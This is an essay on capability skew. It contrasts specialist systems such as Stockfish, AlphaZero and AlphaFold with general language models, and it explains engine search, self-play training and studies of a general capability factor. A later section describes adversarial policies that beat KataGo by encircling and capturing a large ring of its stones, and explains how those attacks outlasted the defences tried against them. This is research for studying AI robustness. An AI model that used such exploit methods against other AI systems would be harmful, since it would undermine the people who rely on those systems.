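# What AlphaFold and chess engines show about separating AI skills from general ability

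## Capability skew and the argument from narrow systems

A specialist system is an AI system built and trained for one task or a few related tasks. Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human but does nothing except chess. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its chemical sequence but cannot hold a conversation, even about proteins. Developers of general-purpose language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead train them to predict text from a huge and varied collection, then tune them to carry out many kinds of task. The same model can draft a letter, fix a bug in a program and explain a point of tax law.

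Chess engines and AlphaFold show that a skill can exist without general ability, but they provide almost no evidence on whether a broad system can lack a given skill. People easily confuse these two questions, so narrow systems can seem to suggest that the developer of a broad model could choose which skills it has, for example making it good at tutoring chemistry but no help with poisons.

### Profiles and skew

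A system's *capability profile* is the list of its scores across many different tasks. *Capability skew* is how far its score on one task differs from what its other scores would predict. If a language model's results in law, biology, coding and reading predict a chess score of about 55 out of 100, then a score of 58 shows hardly any skew, 95 shows a large upward skew, and 3 shows a large downward skew.

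Stockfish has an *isolated skill*, meaning one high skill in a system that has almost no others. The language model that scores 3 on chess has a *missing skill*, meaning one that is absent from a broad system even though the system's other skills would predict it. Stockfish cannot do maths, but maths is not a missing skill in Stockfish, because none of its skills would lead anyone to expect it.

The prediction has to be based on other systems, so skew always depends on a reference group. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) go further. They deny that anyone can rank minds and machines on a single scale of intelligence, because every way of weighting the tasks is arbitrary and a different, equally plausible weighting would give a different order. They consider human abilities uneven too, since people learn language easily but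 are poor at reasoning about abstract propositions. They expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman performance in patterns that look strange to people, and they conclude that an excellent result on one type of task does not justify assuming broad abilities beyond it. Skew depends on a reference group even if one does not accept all of these claims.

### From specialists to a choice of skills

The argument from narrow systems runs like this:

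1. Systems exist that far exceed humans at one task and can do nothing else.
2. So a skill can exist without general ability.
3. So developers could choose which skills their models have.

One working chess engine is enough to show that a skill can exist without general ability. It does not show that developers can choose which skills a general model has. A developer who wants a broad model that cannot do some particular thing needs the reverse, general ability without that skill, and neither case implies the other. A pocket calculator can multiply without knowing any physics, but it does not follow that a person could master physics without being able to multiply.

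Choosing the skills of a broad model could also mean pushing one far ahead of the rest, as in a language model of middling ability that plays chess like a grandmaster. This too requires skew across many skills, which a specialist system doesn't show because it was built for a single task. Its engineers had no other skills to hold steady, so they avoided the problem of *transfer*, where training on one task improves performance on another.

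The fact that some skills can be isolated also doesn't show that every skill can be. Chess is a *closed task*, meaning one with fixed inputs and outputs and an automatic measure of success. In 1950, the mathematician Claude Shannon wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess. According to Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, he chose the game because its legal moves and its goal were both sharply defined. Predicting a protein's structure is a similar kind of task. Persuading a hostile committee is a different kind, and it is unclear what an isolated version of that skill would be, because a persuader has to know so much about people and the subject under discussion. The known specialist systems are therefore a biased sample, drawn from the skills that were easiest to isolate.

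A defender of the argument has one good reply, which is that developers could give up on the broad model and build a specialist system for each skill they want. That version is valid, though whether specialists stay competitive with general-purpose models is a separate and partly empirical question. But its conclusion is now about which systems to build, and no longer about which skills a broad model could be made to have or lack.

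### Why people once expected chess to need general intelligence

The modest claim that a skill can exist without general ability now seems obvious, but serious people doubted it for several decades, at least for chess.

Chess had long been seen as the summit of intellect, and early AI researchers drew on that reputation. Shannon thought that because chess is generally considered to require thinking, a machine that played it well would force us either to admit that machines can think or to narrow the concept of thinking. Herbert Simon, who helped design an early chess program meant to imitate a grandmaster's thought, expected more. He wrote with Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Ensmenger's lecture slides, *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* (2011), date the sentence to 1958,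 but his article on the same theme cites it from a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase.

Douglas Hofstadter made the clearest prediction that top-level chess would never be an isolated skill. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he speculated that programs might someday beat anyone at chess, but that they would have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. He imagined asking one for a game and being told, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry."

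IBM's Deep Blue refuted Hofstadter's prediction. The computer scientist Ernest Davis had already reached that verdict in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, written after Kasparov beat the machine 4–2 in February 1996 (*The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, Scientific American) but before their 1997 rematch. Davis thought a program that could beat almost anyone, built "on the narrowest possible principles", was disproof enough. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue won the six-game rematch 3.5 to 2.5, which Chabris's *Brave New Chess World* describes as the first match defeat of Kasparov's career. A defender of the prediction could still have objected that winning one match by one point doesn't show that a program can beat anyone, but today's chess engines are strong enough to rule out that objection.

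Davis also noted that Deep Blue was narrow even within chess. It could produce extraordinarily good moves, but it could not have answered whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one, or what checkmate is. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, written days after Kasparov's defeat, added that the machine could not recognise a chess piece, pick one up, or talk about the game it had just won. The skill that engineers isolated was therefore smaller than what people mean by "knowing chess", since a person who can play chess can also explain it.

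Opinion then split between Shannon's two options. Simon was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, and he now admitted that he had not foreseen how much computers would rely on brute calculation. Hofstadter took the other option. "I used to think chess required thought," he told a reporter after the 1996 match, in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." The philosopher John Searle said in the same article that the match mattered no more than a pocket calculator's arithmetic.

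After a machine won at chess, the game counted for less as a proxy for thinking. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* roughly treats this as goalpost-moving, which is partly right. But people also learned something from the win. They had inferred from human players that strong chess comes with a strong general mind, and that inference failed outside humans, so it was reasonable to drop the proxy. Whether Deep Blue was thinking doesn't affect the question of whether skills separate, because it had one skill either way.

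Ensmenger argues that the deep-search methods that won computer chess tournaments drew researchers away from more general work, and that computer chess produced little fundamental theory despite its success. Decades of progress in chess led to little progress elsewhere, which fits with chess skill being separable from general ability from the start. But the history of one research field is weak evidence about how abilities relate inside a machine.

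### What chess skill indicates in people, and in machines

Even in humans, chess skill was not a very good proxy for general cognitive ability. *The relationship between cognitive ability and chess skill* (Burgoyne, Sala and colleagues, 2016) pooled 19 studies with 1,779 participants and found an average correlation of 0.24 between the two. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that goes along with variation in the other, so cognitive ability accounted for roughly 6% of the differences in chess skill. The correlation for numerical ability was higher, at 0.35, which accounts for about 12%. Visuospatial ability, which many people would guess matters most in a board game, had a correlation of only 0.13.

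The link is also weaker among ranked players and adults. Burgoyne and colleagues found that fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, correlated with chess skill at 0.32 among unranked players and 0.14 among ranked ones. The correlation was 0.32 among young players and 0.11 among adults.

Some of that fading may be an artefact of samples in which everyone is fairly bright, since brightness then cannot explain much of the difference between people. In Medical Xpress (2016), Alexander Burgoyne compared this to the world's best basketball players, among whom height barely correlates with scoring because all of them are tall. One of the researchers suggested another explanation in MSUToday, Michigan State University's news site: with enough practice, players may get around limits in their ability. The data do not clearly distinguish between these explanations, and both could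 be true. Either way, a high chess rating is weak evidence of a person's general ability, and even weaker if we already know the person is a serious player.

In a machine, the same rating is not evidence of general ability. The reason is clearest in the distinction between skill and intelligence that the AI researcher François Chollet drew in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines skill as how well a system performs a task, and intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills, given what its makers built into it and how much experience it has had. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarizes Chollet's point as being that training data can produce skill without any general capacity to reason.

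If a twelve-year-old reaches an Elo rating of 2000 after three years of playing chess, the result shows that the child learns well. An Elo rating measures playing strength from game results and is comparable only within one pool of players. Burgoyne and colleagues note that people rated above 2000 usually count as experts. The child reached that level in a few thousand hours, starting with no knowledge of openings or tactics and with a brain that did not evolve for chess. A child who learns chess well has some chance of learning other things well, so the rating is also some evidence of broader ability.

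Davis described Deep Blue as having no capacity for learning at all, so its chess skill is not evidence that it could learn anything else. The skill came from the engineers who wrote the search and evaluation rules, and from hardware that, by McDermott's figure, went through 200 million move sequences a second. If the result is evidence of anyone's general ability, it is the engineers'. Programs that learn chess by themselves complicate this a little, since they do acquire the skill. But a chess rating doesn't show what else they could learn with the same machinery, or how much training that would take.

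### The general capability factor

We can infer little about an unknown machine's other abilities from a high score on one task. Among language models, though, scores on different tests are highly correlated, which is the main statistical reason to doubt that developers can give a model some skills without others.

The method comes from the study of human intelligence. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists call this pattern, in which all the correlations are positive, a positive manifold. Factor analysis and the related principal component analysis find the single dimension that accounts for the most variation in people's scores. When these methods are applied to AI models, the dimension that accounts for most of the differences between their benchmark scores is called the *general capability factor*.

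The arithmetic is simple in an idealised case. Take K tests, and suppose that every pair of them correlates at the same value r, with r zero or above. The first component then accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K.

With five tests and r = 0.875, the first dimension's share of the variance is 4.5 / 5, or 90%. With five unrelated tests it is still 1 / 5, or 20%, because the first dimension always accounts for at least as much variance as a single test. With twelve unrelated tests it is about 8%, so a share of variance can only be interpreted alongside the number of tests.

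Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, report that a general factor explains 40 to 50% of the variance in test scores in human samples. In their own study, they treated language models as the test-takers and, according to Krakauer, found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found 75%, and Krakauer's own analysis gave 90%.

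| Study | Systems tested | Tests | Method | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models from the Hugging Face repository | 12 | Confirmatory factor analysis | about 66% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models listed by Artificial Analysis | 10 | Principal axis factoring | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 major releases with complete scores | 5 | Principal component analysis | 90% |

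The samples differ too much for the last column to show a trend or to be read as three estimates of one number. In the version of their paper published in the journal *Intelligence*, Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models whose scores they downloaded in March 2024. Many were slight variations on one another. They clustered near-identical models together, dropped those that had since vanished from the site, and then removed models of the same size with similar names, which left 591. Two larger versions of the sample gave very similar results. Even so, a fair number of the remaining models were presumably made by further training of the same few base models, and such models resemble each other for reasons unrelated to a general factor.

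Haznitrama and colleagues used a newer collection and ten widely reported benchmarks. A standard check for the number of factors pointed to one, and every benchmark correlated strongly with it, with loadings above 0.76. They take this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, many of which measure the same underlying thing. They also built their own tests based on clinical ones, and scores on one of these, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated at just 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. That figure is uncertain because it comes from only ten models, but it suggests that part of the factor's dominance comes from which tests people choose to run.

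Krakauer's 90% is the most impressive figure, but it comes from the smallest sample. Only 19 of his 39 models had scores on all five benchmarks. They range from Llama 2, released in 2023, to the reasoning models that appeared from late 2024, and nearly everything improved over that period. Two unrelated abilities will correlate strongly if both improve every year, and Krakauer says this inflates the correlations. When he split the models by period, using four benchmarks, the first component's share was 92% for the eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% for the four released after September 2024. He acknowledges that four models can't establish much, but the drop is at least what one would expect if developers had begun to push some skills, such as long chains of mathematical reasoning, harder than others.

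None of these studies identifies what produces the factor. Krakauer borrows a distinction from psychology between a general factor as a statistical summary of scores that correlate and a general factor as a single capacity that causes the correlation. Language models share an architecture and a training objective, which might amount to a common cause. They also share much of their training text, and their developers tune them against the same benchmarks. If one capacity drives every score, it will be hard to remove chess skill without also reducing maths skill. If the scores rise together mainly because every developer trains every model on some of everything, changing the training data might be enough to remove one skill.

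### A worked example

Suppose five language models score 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 on a chess test and 25, 35, 45, 55 and 65 on a maths test. Each model's maths score is its chess score plus 5, so the correlation is 1 and one dimension accounts for all of the variance. Someone who saw only these data would probably conclude that chess and maths are the same ability.

Now add one chess engine, which scores 100 on chess and 0 on maths. The average chess score becomes 50 and the average maths score 37.5. To get the correlation, multiply each system's distance from the chess average by its distance from the maths average and add up the results, which gives −1,250. The squared distances sum to 4,000 for chess and 2,687.5 for maths. Then

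r = −1,250 / √(4,000 × 2,687.5) ≈ −0.38.

One new system has turned a perfect positive correlation into a negative one. Nothing about the five language models changed.

With two tests, the leading dimension accounts for (1 + |r|) / 2 of the variance, where |r| is the absolute value of the correlation between them. That share is 100% before the chess engine is added and 69% afterwards. A share of 69% would look respectable in the table above, but the dimension no longer measures general ability, because chess and maths are now at opposite ends of it and a system scores high by being good at one and bad at the other. The published factors don't have this problem. All five of Krakauer's benchmarks loaded on his first component in the same direction and by nearly the same amount, and the loadings in the data of Haznitrama and colleagues were all large and positive.

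Next take the engine out and add a broad model with a hole in it, scoring 65 on maths and 0 on chess. The correlation across the six is about 0.19. So a missing skill would wreck the pattern nearly as thoroughly as an isolated one does. (On two tests alone the two cases are hard to tell apart, since each is a high score next to a zero. Only a longer profile, with law and biology and coding in it, would show which system is broad.)

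The factor therefore describes the systems that were tested, not all possible systems. If a new language model is made in the usual way, its maths score is a decent guide to its coding score, and the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects otherwise. The factor is a much weaker guide to a model whose developers set out to leave something in or out, because the samples consist of models as developers ordinarily release them. Chess engines could not have appeared in the data at all. Stockfish cannot take a test of school maths or general knowledge, so an analysis like Krakauer's, which keeps only systems with a result on every benchmark, would have excluded it.

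## How chess engines became superhuman at one game

Stockfish cannot take a maths test because it accepts only chess positions and returns only moves and scores. Programs have become superhuman within those limits in two ways. Stockfish examines an enormous number of positions and spends very little time on each. AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, examines about a thousandth as many but runs each through a much larger neural network that learned chess by playing against itself.

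### How Stockfish searches

Stockfish stores the board as a set of 64-bit numbers called bitboards, one for each kind of piece. Each binary digit stands for a square, so the number for white pawns has a 1 wherever a white pawn stands and a 0 everywhere else. Many chess operations therefore need very little computation. Shifting the white pawns' number by eight places moves every pawn up one rank at once, and comparing the result with the empty squares shows which pawns can advance. A few other values record facts that the piece positions don't show, such as whether each side may still castle.

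The program builds a tree by generating the legal moves from the current position, then the replies to them, then the replies to those. An evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch. In the small example below, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the scores are in pawns from White's point of view.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Value of the move |
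|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 | +4 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +5 | +6 | −2 |
| C | +3 | 0 | +7 | 0 |

Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each of White's moves is worth the lowest number in its row, and White should play A. This method of alternately taking minimums and maximums is called minimax.

Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer while evaluating fewer positions. Suppose the program has finished row A and knows White can get at least +1. It then looks at Black's first reply to B and finds −2. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −2, which is worse than the +1 from A. In row C the first reply scores +3, so the program checks the second. That scores 0, which is below +1, so it skips the third. It has evaluated six positions instead of nine. Alpha is the best score White has secured so far, and beta is the equivalent for Black,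 which allows similar cuts at deeper levels.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had examined B first, then C, then A, it would have needed all nine evaluations. With perfect ordering, a tree with 35 moves in every position and a depth of eight half-moves needs about 3 million evaluations instead of 2.25 trillion. Engine programmers therefore put a lot of effort into making the program guess the best move and search it first.

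*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the 2016 version of Stockfish chose its moves. It searched shallowly first and used the results to order the moves for a deeper search. It stored positions it had already scored, since different move orders often lead to the same position. It also searched unpromising moves less deeply, using rules based on chess knowledge. Unlike alpha-beta cuts, these reductions can be wrong, and they help only because they are right often enough. Before scoring a position, Stockfish played out pending captures, a step called quiescence search, because a count of the pieces is misleading halfway through an exchange of queens.

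People came up with most of these rules, but the developers generally keep a change only if it does well in automatic testing. Volunteers donate computer time to a system called Fishtest, which plays tens of thousands of games between the modified version of Stockfish and the existing one.

### The small network that scores positions

Until 2020 Stockfish's evaluation function was a weighted sum of features such as material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. Programmers chose the features and gave each a weight. In August 2020 the developers added a neural network called NNUE, short for "efficiently updatable neural network" (the letters run backwards). Yu Nasu had invented it for shogi, or Japanese chess.

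The network has to be very fast. In a 2018 match, Stockfish examined about 60 million positions a second on 44 processor cores, so each core spent less than a microsecond on each position. A better evaluation that took a hundred times as long would reduce the search depth so much that the program would probably play worse.

NNUE is fast because a chess move changes very little of the board. Each input is a yes-or-no fact such as "my king is on g1 and there is a white knight on f3". Stockfish 14 has 45,056 inputs per side (11 kinds of piece × 64 piece squares × 64 king squares), according to the Chess Programming Wiki. Almost all are zero because a board holds at most 32 pieces.

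The first layer of the 2020 network turned these inputs into two lists of 256 numbers, one for each king. Each input had 256 weights, and each list was the sum of the weights for its active inputs. When a knight moved from g1 to f3, the program subtracted the weights for the knight on g1 and added those for the knight on f3. This took 512 additions and subtractions per list, compared with 7,680 to sum 30 pieces from scratch. The program had to rebuild a list only when its king moved, because every input in that list depended on the king's square. *Stockfish NNUE* gives the sizes of the later layers as 2 × 256 × 32, 32 × 32 and 32 × 1, which is about 17,400 weights in total, very few for a neural network.

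The new network roughly halved the number of positions Stockfish could examine per second, but the program became much stronger. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports a 60,000-game test in which the version with the network won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points. Stockfish 16.1 later removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether.

People still choose which chess facts the network receives. Stockfish 18 added inputs that show which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19 added inputs for pairs of pawns. The developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish, the best-known descendant of the handcrafted engines, has therefore learned much of how it evaluates positions from a system that learned by self-play.

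### Stockfish's rating and the best human rating

Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is the current version. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18. Stockfish is rated about 3650 on CCRL, a rating list for computer programs. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached.

The Elo formula turns a rating gap into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400)).

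A rating gap of 768 points gives an expected score of 0.988 per game, or nearly 99 points in 100 games. This is only a rough estimate, because players in the engines' rating pool have played almost no games against players in Carlsen's.

In 2014 Stockfish 5, running without its opening book or endgame tables, beat Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked fifth in the world, by 1.5 to 0.5 in two games that he began with an extra pawn. Stockfish's developers later estimated that version 11, which predates the neural network, would be level with the human champion if it had a thousandth of the champion's thinking time, or about seven seconds against two hours. Nobody played such a match, but Stockfish has since gained several hundred Elo points, so the estimate looks conservative.

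Stockfish is also the strongest of the engines. It won the final of the 2026 Top Chess Engine Championship with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

### AlphaZero's two outputs

AlphaZero has no handcrafted evaluation and none of the chess-specific search rules described above. It has a neural network, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). Here s is the position, θ stands for all the network's adjustable weights, and the network returns two things:

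- p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and amounts to a guess at which moves are worth looking at.
- v is a single number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move, where −1 is a loss, 0 a draw and +1 a win.

The network receives the board as 119 grids of 8 × 8 numbers. Fourteen grids describe one position (six for each player's pieces and two for repetitions), and the network receives the last eight positions, which makes 112. The other seven hold the player's colour, the move count, castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The network assigns a probability to each of 4,672 moves, 73 from each of the 64 squares. Many are illegal in any given position, and the program sets their probabilities to zero.

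### The rule for choosing what to search

AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search, adding one position to its tree on each pass. A pass starts at the current position and follows moves until it reaches a position the program hasn't yet evaluated. The network scores that position, and the program updates the running average of every move on the path with that score. During training, AlphaZero made 800 passes for every move it played.

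At each step down the tree, the rule favours moves with a high average score, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. The standard version, called PUCT, picks the move with the largest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average score so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries across all moves in that position, and c sets how much the program explores. (This c is a different constant from the one in the training formula below.)

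Take three moves after 100 passes, with c = 1:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Exploration bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.5 | 80 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.4 | 19 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| C | −0.40 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The next pass goes to B, although A has the better average, because the search has tried B much less often than the network's probability would justify. B's bonus shrinks with every visit, so if B keeps averaging 0.20, the search returns to A after six more passes. When the search ends in match play, the program plays the move with the most visits, which would be A here.

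A neural network sometimes gives a position a badly wrong score. Minimax can carry a single such error all the way up the tree because it selects extreme values. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging lets the errors in a large tree cancel out. Before AlphaZero, chess programs that averaged scores in their search had been much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

### Learning from self-play

AlphaZero's network began with random weights, so its first games were close to random play. The same network played both sides, with the tree search choosing the moves. When a game ended, the program had two pieces of information about every position in it: who eventually won, and how the search had divided its visits. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce the loss

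l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖².

- z is the actual result of the game, −1, 0 or +1, and v is the network's prediction of it. The first term is large when the prediction was far off.
- π is the list of visit shares from the search, and p is the network's list of move probabilities. The second term multiplies each share by the logarithm of the matching probability and adds up the products. With its minus sign, it is smallest when p equals π.
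- ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights, and c is a small constant. This term discourages very large weights, which helps to prevent overfitting.

In the example above, the visit shares are 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01, and the network's probabilities were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, so the second term is about 0.75. It would be 0.54 if the network had matched the search exactly. If the player went on to win (z = 1) and the network had predicted 0.2, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

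The method works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network would alone. Training moves the network's first guesses towards the search's results. The improved network then makes the next search better, which provides a better target for further training. The program uses no human games, but it needs the rules to generate legal moves and recognise the end of a game.

### Training time and the match against Stockfish

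Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full results in *Science* in 2018. Their paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, reports that AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours and passed Stockfish's strength after four. Training was this fast mostly because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors generated the games. One processor would have needed about five years to do the same work. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, according to the 2017 preprint.

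In the main match, AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero scored 57.5% of the points, a lead of about 52 Elo points. In an earlier 100-game match at one minute per move, described in the preprint, it won 28 games and drew 72. It also won matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book.

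It is hard to say how much of AlphaZero's lead came from its method, because Stockfish ran on ordinary processors while AlphaZero also used four specialised ones, and the two kinds of hardware aren't directly comparable. Still, AlphaZero examined only 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and it won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time.

AlphaZero's lead over Stockfish did not last. By early 2020, before Stockfish had any neural network, its developers measured it as 150 Elo points stronger than the version that lost to AlphaZero. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so there has been no rematch.

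### One algorithm, three networks

DeepMind used the same method for chess, shogi and Go. The network design and settings were the same except for the amount of random exploration and the learning rate schedule. But the researchers trained a separate network for each game.

| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 8 × 8 | 9 × 9 | 19 × 19 |
| Input grids | 119 | 362 | 17 |
| Possible moves in the output | 4,672 | 11,259 | 362 |
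| Training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 13 days |
| Opponent | Stockfish | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero |
| Result | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games | won 91.2% of games | won 61% of games |

One method working three times is impressive, especially since the network design came from Go and suits chess less well. Its layers apply the same calculation at every point of the board and mostly combine information from neighbouring points. This works well for Go, where a stone follows the same rules wherever it stands, but in chess a pawn's options depend on its rank and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

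Only the training procedure is general, though, not the three trained networks. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a trained shogi network cannot play Go well, which if anything understates the problem. The shogi network takes 362 input grids and the Go network takes 17, so the shogi network would need new layers to accept a Go position. Its outputs also describe shogi moves. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), calls the result an important step towards general systems, but concedes that AI systems that master a specific skill often fail on even slightly modified tasks.

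AlphaZero is general as a method, since it can acquire at least three skills, but the finished chess player has an isolated skill, just as Stockfish does. People who cite AlphaZero as evidence for either side often mean different things by the name.

### What the designs leave no room for

AlphaZero's chess network takes in 7,616 numbers and returns 4,673, which are the move probabilities and one estimate of the result. It has no inputs or outputs for words or pictures. Stockfish's network returns only a single score. Neither program could take in a question about why it had just sacrificed a knight, or give an answer. More training would not help, because training changes a network's weights but not its input and output formats.

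This is a stronger limit than lack of practice. A person who has never studied law can read a legal textbook and start learning, but AlphaZero cannot take a textbook as input. The explanations of its style that interested chess players came from people, including the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, who studied thousands of its games for a book.

The limits also apply within chess. Neither program has an input for the opponent's habits, so neither can choose traps based on what a particular opponent tends to fall for. Human players often do this, though the programs hardly need to.

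### Positions that people judge better

An engine can win nearly every game and still badly misjudge some positions. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that Stockfish does not understand chess better than all humans in all situations. Its main example is a fortress, a position where the weaker side cannot win but the stronger side cannot break through. In the example, White has extra pieces that can achieve nothing, and Black can keep moving the king back and forth. A human can tell that the game is a draw. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White until its search gets close enough to the fifty-move rule, under which a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

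A commenter replied that this would not be hard to fix. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has historically not added enough strength in Fishtest to justify the extra complexity, but a version of Stockfish slightly weaker overall could probably handle them. The essay's author accepted that this problem could probably be fixed but maintained that it reflects a deeper flaw, because the program evaluates a position piece by piece while a human takes it in as a whole. Stockfish 18's developers have since reported that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions".

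The commenter better explains why the weakness lasted so long. Fishtest rewards winning games against a near-copy of the program, and a rare misjudgement barely affects the results. The essay also has little evidence, only one constructed position and one puzzle that the author remembers but has lost. Mistaking a draw for a win seldom loses a game. The example shows that "superhuman at chess" doesn't mean "better than humans at every chess judgement", but it doesn't give anyone a way to beat Stockfish.

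### Beating a superhuman Go program

Researchers found a way to beat a superhuman program at Go, a game in which players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group by leaving no empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, called the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. KataGo was then the strongest publicly available Go program, and it had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero.

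The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attackers had to be able to run that network but didn't need to see its weights. They first trained the adversary against weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

In the first successful attack, which was close to a technicality, the adversary led KataGo to pass too early, ending the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules that Go programs use. Wang and colleagues blocked this trick and trained a new adversary. It let KataGo form a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounded and captured the group while KataGo failed to respond to the danger in time. The new adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo searched enough to be superhuman, and 72% when KataGo examined 10 million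 positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that amateurs beat it. KataGo beats professionals, professionals would beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, as in rock-paper-scissors. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because they give each player one number and assume that the higher-rated player usually wins. Human experts also learned the ring strategy and used it, without a computer's help, to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

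### Attempts to repair the weakness

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the updated program defended well against the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences by training new adversaries against each (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

Besides KataGo's own extra training, they tried nine rounds of training in which KataGo learned to resist the latest adversary and the adversary then learned to beat the improved KataGo. They also replaced KataGo's convolutional network, the type AlphaZero uses, with a vision transformer, a design that doesn't assume neighbouring points matter most. All three defended programs lost to new attacks. The table gives some results for the first two defences. Search means the number of tree-search visits KataGo made per move.

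| Defence | Attack | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 version | Trick that makes KataGo give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | New adversary with a ring attack | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so KataGo was superhuman in all four rows. The defences helped somewhat, since KataGo was harder to beat when it searched more, and the defended versions beat the adversaries they had trained against. But the adversary that won 81% of its games was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat.

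Most of the effective attacks were still versions of the ring, differing in size and in the stones inside them. A person can learn the general idea and apply it to any ring. KataGo learned to handle the examples it had trained on but failed on similar ones.

The transformer result rules out the convolutional design as the cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so it may never reach the positions where they would make it lose. The researchers did not test this directly, and adding a different kind of opponent in the arms race wasn't enough to remove the problem.

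Neither study attacked a chess engine, and a similar attack might be harder against Stockfish because its search checks forcing sequences very thoroughly. The fortress example still resembles the Go results in one respect. Fishtest and self-play both measure a program mainly against versions of itself, so a mistake that those opponents never exploit can persist through any number of games.

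## How AlphaFold predicts protein structures

AlphaZero made its own training data by playing against itself. Simulating protein folding from physics is too slow and too inaccurate for most proteins, so AlphaFold's developers had to train it on structures that scientists had worked out in laboratories. They also built much more knowledge of the subject into the network than AlphaZero's developers did.

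### From a sequence to a shape

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, often several hundred of them. Biologists write each of the twenty main kinds found in living things as a letter, so a string of letters describes the whole chain. They call each amino acid in the chain a residue. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold takes the string and predicts the 3D position of every atom except the hydrogens. This is a closed task, because anyone can compare the predicted positions with a measured structure.

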